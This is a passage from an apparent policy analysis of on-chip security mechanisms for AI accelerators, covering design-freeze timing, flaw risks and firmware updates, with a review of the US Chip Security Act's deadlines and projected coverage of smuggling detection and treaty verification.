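|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 61% |
| 1 | 34% | 41% |
| 2 | 13% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 18% |

If the flaw lets owners bypass the mechanism, a flawed chip is about as bad as a legacy chip. The same chips would have shipped with no mechanism if the government had waited those two years. So an early attempt that fails gives no worse coverage than waiting, as long as work on a better version continues and nobody counts the flawed chips as covered.

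If a flaw lets an attacker shut chips down, faster growth raises the peak exposure, because legacy chips, which don't have the flaw, make up a smaller share of the total. With 2.5-fold growth, 84 percent of the world's AI computing power would be exposed when the corrected design arrived, compared with 61 percent at 1.5-fold growth. The exposure would then fall quickly, but one successful attack at the peak could do more harm than years of incomplete coverage.

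Buyers' distrust can also cancel the benefit of an early start. In the generation table, starting with Feynman leaves 8 percent uncovered, and starting a year later leaves 20 percent. The later start would leave less uncovered in January 2032 if the early start led the makers of more than about 13 percent of new computing power to stay out, and a year of audits would have kept them in.

There is therefore a strong case for waiting to add mechanisms that can stop a chip, but a weak one for delaying those that only report. A faulty reporting feature wastes some silicon and may leak information, which is serious for some owners, but it cannot switch off a datacenter.

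### Fixing the parts and leaving the rules open

Makers could build only general-purpose parts into the chip and put the rules in firmware that they can update later. The secure processor that Petrie and Aarne would add to existing servers could instead go into the chip, with an accurate clock, protected storage and a way to monitor the accelerator's work. The firmware would contain everything still under debate, such as how many operations trigger a report and who receives it.

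This sets separate deadlines for the hardware and the rules. Nvidia would have to choose the parts by Feynman's design freeze, in mid-2027 at the latest. Governments could keep negotiating the rules at least until the chips shipped in late 2028, and could change them afterwards. For a 2032 target, that gives governments several more years to settle the rules.

The hardware still limits what later firmware can do. If the secure processor has no access to the traffic between chips, no update will let it measure that traffic reliably. Designers therefore have to guess which kinds of information a future rule will require, which is easier than guessing the rule itself. This is a reason to give the processor broad access, but buyers who fear surveillance will object to that.

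Updates raise a similar problem, because a buyer who accepts an updatable mechanism is accepting rules that nobody has written yet. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it. They also consider a permanent fallback, a minimum set of rules that would always let the chip run at reduced speed and that no update could revoke. This would reassure buyers, but if someone found a security hole in the fallback, no one could close it without the owner's cooperation.

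Owners may also decline to install an update. This is tolerable if the mechanism only reports, because each report can include the version of the rules that produced it. Forcing an update would require the chip to have an expiring licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but create more work for owners and more chances for a mistake to stop the chip.

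The compromise works best for reporting. A maker could add the secure processor, the signing key and a tamper-resistant counter to the next open design, publish them for inspection, and leave out any circuit that could stop the accelerator. If a treaty later required enforcement, governments would have to wait for makers to produce another generation of hardware. A dormant off-switch would avoid that delay, but an attacker might find a way to use it before any government used it.

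### When to move the deadline

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is a 10 percent target for January 2032, with 2.5-fold growth, a six-year service life and every maker taking part.

| Change | All new chips must carry the mechanism from | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 2029 | – |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold | October 2027 | 21 months earlier |
| Production stops in January 2031 | July 2028 | 12 months earlier |
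| Target of 5% | October 2028 | 9 months earlier |
| Makers of 95% of new computing power take part | November 2028 | 8 months earlier |
| Service life of 9 years | Late June 2029 | 2 weeks earlier |
| Growth rises to 3.3-fold | January 2030 | 7 months later |
| Target of 20% | April 2030 | 9 months later |
| Makers of 87% of new computing power take part | Never early enough | – |

The best reason to decide sooner is a sign of a slowdown, such as a fall in chip orders lasting several quarters or serious negotiations over a production cap. At 1.5-fold growth, raising the service life from six years to nine moves the deadline another 11 months earlier.

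A working retrofit would justify a later date than the one in the table. If signed firmware could provide adequate evidence from the last generation of chips built without the mechanism, the date would move one year later for each year of shipments the firmware covered. Proof that chipmakers can reliably take a security feature from specification to shipment in under two years would let them start later, but would not change the date.

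The decision should also depend on the type of flaw that testing finds. If testers found before the freeze that an outsider could shut chips down, the maker should remove that function or leave the mechanism out of that generation, even though a year's delay would raise the uncovered share from 8 to 20 percent. If they found only that a determined owner could bypass the reports, shipping the mechanism would still be better than omitting it, as long as regulators knew not to rely on it against such an owner.

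## Checking a legal deadline: the US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they haven't been smuggled. Chipmakers could meet its main deadline, one year after enactment, without designing a new chip. But the bill exempts chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would cover at most 17 percent of the world total a year after the requirement took effect and at most 26 percent after three years. An optional second stage could require new hardware, but on the bill's timetable it would come too late for Nvidia's Feynman chips.

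### Almost law

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a companion bill in the House. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

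By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures in the NDAA. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the measures for the first time the day before (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators had not yet published the final NDAA, so the bill was not law and its wording could still change.

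The fullest recent wording is in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the House's defence bill in June. The dates below assume that the final law follows this text and the president signs it in late December 2026.

### How the time limits grew

| | Senate text, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
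|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism required | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion or tampering | Yes, within 180 days | Yes, within 1 year | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Time to require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | 2 years after the assessment | 2 years after the assessment |
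| If the Commerce Department finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |
| Latest date for the stronger mechanisms, counting from the first assessment | 3 years after enactment | 4 years after enactment | 4 years after enactment |

The June text also requires Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it plans to propose and to publish draft rules within 270 days. After its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, Commerce must repeat the assessment annually for three years. Each assessment allows another two years for a requirement, so the last assessment could lead to a requirement as late as seven years after enactment.

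Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, thinks these limits are far too long and suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, extended them. Rehman describes the post as a quick reading by someone with no legal experience, but it reports the dates accurately. Whether industry pressure extended the limits is harder to establish. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows "180 days" crossed out and replaced with "one year". That draft dates from July 2025, eight months before the association objected publicly, though companies could have lobbied privately before then.

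The limits are maximums, and Rehman wants voters to press Commerce to act sooner. That is sensible for the basic requirement, because the bill restricts Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. A year gives officials time to consult the public and write a rule, but they don't have to wait for new techniques to be invented.

### An audit counts as a chip security mechanism

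The bill's central term, "chip security mechanism", is much broader than an on-chip mechanism. It includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The June text lists these examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site that the US government approved for the chips;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls their operation, repair and disposal, or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
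- location checks in which a chip responds to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The bill calls the company's statements "attestations". They are unrelated to the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs, and a company could make them without changing its chips.

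Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a datacenter in Ireland but require location checks from a small cloud company in Malaysia.

Rehman points out that "periodic" audit visits may be announced in advance, so an owner could prepare for them, as the smuggler in the reported Malaysian case did. Commerce could fix this by requiring some surprise visits in its rules.

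It would have few people to make such visits. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the March text, the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would also write the rules, process licence applications and prepare reports. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from companies.

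The June text cannot be read as instructing Commerce to require an off-switch, a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. These limits don't remove Commerce's powers under other laws, but chipmakers have little reason to expect the bill to lead to such a requirement.

### The bill's dates and the next chip designs

If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the basic requirement must be in place by late December 2027. The chips on sale then will include Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Rubin Ultra, and it is already too late to change their designs. These chips could still comply, because Nvidia's existing software can report which country a chip is in, and audits need no new technology.

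Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms, such as ways to prevent owners from tampering with chips, but the best of these may need new hardware. The next table compares the bill's latest dates with the estimated design calendar for Nvidia's chips, assuming a new architecture every two years and an update in between.

| Date | Latest date for a step in the bill | Nvidia's estimated position |
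|---|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Report on the basic mechanisms | Feynman's design probably frozen |
| September 2027 | Draft rules | – |
| December 2027 | Basic requirement in place | Rubin Ultra on sale |
| December 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Feynman on sale, and the next architecture at or near its design freeze |
| December 2030 | Stronger mechanisms from that assessment required | The architecture after Feynman on sale |

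The July 2027 report must also identify research that could make the mechanisms harder to defeat. Even this early hint would probably come slightly too late for Feynman.

The design freeze for the architecture after Feynman would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2029, so an assessment published in December 2028 might come too late to affect it. Even if the assessment came in time, the two years allowed for a requirement are the minimum realistic time for a simple hardware feature to go from specification to shipment. A more complicated feature would have to wait for a later design, or Commerce would have to write a rule that no chip already in production could meet.

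Shortening the two-year implementation period would make this worse. Finishing the assessment sooner would help, because if Commerce told makers by early 2028 which parts it wanted, they could include them in the next architecture before its freeze. The final requirement could still take effect in 2030.

### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Supporters said in May 2025 that the technology for location checks already existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new" and "untested" and might be infeasible.

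Foster recalls that Nvidia privately thought chip tracking was feasible, but this remains unconfirmed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Nvidia representatives were working with Foster on the bill's technical questions. But Foster has an interest in showing that the bill is practical.

Nvidia's actions are better evidence of whether country-level reporting is feasible. Two months after the association objected, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available, and it has since decided to require the tool for many foreign cloud companies. Nvidia would be unlikely to require this of its own customers if it thought such reporting was infeasible.

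The association's description, "untested", may still be accurate. Fleet Intelligence relies on the owner's cooperation, and nobody has shown publicly that it can withstand a smuggler who tries to fake a chip's location. The bill calls for "reliable verification", which could mean anything from an honest company's report to a check that a hostile government couldn't fool. Commerce would resolve much of the dispute about feasibility by stating what level of verification it expects.

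The June text already makes some concessions to the objection. The basic mechanisms must be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which have to be technically feasible and cost-effective. If location checks work badly on some chips, Commerce can accept audits instead. These concessions make the one-year deadline easy to meet, so meeting it may be weak evidence that the checks work well.

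### Exports only

The bill applies to datacenter chips and computers that fall under specified US export controls, plus close equivalents. It leaves out ordinary processors and network switches. A covered chip needs a mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or makes an "in-country transfer", which US export law defines as a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

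Chips already abroad are therefore exempt for as long as they stay with the same user and do the same kind of work. Steady 2.5-fold growth would bring the world's stock to 125 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If 28 percent of that stock were outside the United States, about 35 million would be abroad before the basic requirement had to take effect, compared with about 22 million under the original 180-day limit. The longer deadline could exempt another 13 million, roughly 20 times the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

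The rule on transfers could later bring some of these chips under the bill. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company sells its H100s to a local university in 2029. The sale would be an in-country transfer, so the chips would need a mechanism. Nvidia's software already supports H100s but not A100s, which would need an audit or another method. The rule is useful because second owners are the hardest to trace, but it depends on sellers obeying the law, and someone selling to a smuggler would not.

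Commerce could also check the owner and location of any covered chip that has been exported, which appears to include chips sent abroad before the law. But its power to demand information for its records applies to companies involved with chips "being exported" or transferred. Commerce might therefore be able to look for an older chip but not require its owner to report it.

### Coverage after one, two and three years

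Nothing need be covered in the first year after enactment. From then on, the covered share of the world's computing power follows from the formula for makers who stay out, with chips sold in the United States treated in the same way:

covered share = share of new computing power sold abroad × (1 − legacy share)

About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, so we assume that 28 percent of new computing power goes abroad. With 2.5-fold annual growth and a six-year service life, legacy chips make up 40 percent of total computing power one year after the requirement takes effect. The requirement then covers 0.28 × 0.60, or 17 percent, of the total.

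The table uses December 2027 as the requirement's assumed effective date, except where the deadline is 180 days. It does not account for legacy chips that gain a mechanism when they change hands.

| Assumption | December 2028 | December 2029 | December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% of new computing power goes abroad | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| 22% goes abroad, as in the first half of 2026 | 13% | 19% | 21% |
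| 28% goes abroad, but growth slows to 1.5-fold | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| 28% goes abroad, and half of it relies on company statements that do not count as coverage | 8% | 12% | 13% |
| 28% goes abroad, with the original 180-day deadline | 21% | 25% | 27% |
| The law also covers chips in the United States, and makers of 3% of new computing power stay out | 58% | 82% | 91% |

The 28 percent is an upper bound because it includes chips from Huawei, which would not follow an American rule. Huawei made about 3 percent of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. The half in the fourth row is only illustrative, but American cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips and would have good reason to choose a written statement over new software.

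Restoring the 180-day deadline would raise coverage in December 2028 from 17 to 21 percent. Including American chips would raise it to 58 percent. People who want to use the bill to oversee AI development therefore have more to gain from arguing for a broader scope than for an earlier deadline.

For efforts against smuggling, the relevant figure is the covered share of computing power outside the United States. If computing power abroad grows as fast as the world total, that share would be about 54 percent after one year, 75 percent after two and 84 percent after three. These figures count Huawei's chips in the total but not as covered. Such coverage would be respectable for an export rule, provided the mechanisms work.

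Coverage could also fall if Commerce waived the requirements. To do so, it would have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips that the rule doesn't cover. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice, with supporting figures. These conditions make a casual waiver unlikely, but a rapid rise in sales of Chinese chips could provide grounds for one.

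### Finding smuggled chips and verifying limits on AI

The bill's supporters have a narrow aim. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* presents the bill as a way to keep American chips from China while expanding sales elsewhere. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would "detect and prevent" smuggling. The June text focuses mostly on detection, since it does not call for chips that stop working when they reach the wrong country.

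Verifying a limit on AI development requires an inspector to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is. 9,000 H100s could reach a training limit of 10^26 operations in a year while sitting in an approved datacenter and passing every location check. An inspector would also need access to American datacenters, because no rival government would accept a limit on training if the United States, which has most of the computing power, exempted its own chips from the checks.

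Congress has moved the bill further from this second purpose. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which could show what a chip was computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June text omits both from its list. Commerce could still study them under a general clause about preventing unauthorised use, but it would not have to.

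Some of what remains could serve both purposes. A secure key that lets a chip prove its identity during a location check could also sign a record of the chip's use. Protection against tampering would make both location reports and usage records more trustworthy. Staff who learned to audit exported chips could later inspect chips under a treaty.

The most useful common feature is the record of each exported chip's location and current user. The June text allows but does not require Commerce to keep one. Rehman wants to make it compulsory because it would help both present enforcement and later treaty verification. That seems right, but a treaty would also need a similar record for chips in the United States, which the bill does not provide.

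A treaty would also need China's cooperation, which would be hard to get for a system built to catch Chinese smugglers. Beijing condemned the plan to add the three export-control bills to the NDAA, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust location reports that pass through an American company's servers. They might accept the same signing key if they could examine its design and receive its reports directly.

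Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would be closer to what is needed to limit AI development, but it would also revive the fear of a remote off-switch that the June text was meant to calm. If the licence depended on new circuits, a bill introduced in 2027 would almost certainly come too late for Feynman. A licence based on signed firmware could start sooner and reach some chips already in service, but it would offer less protection against a government determined to defeat it.
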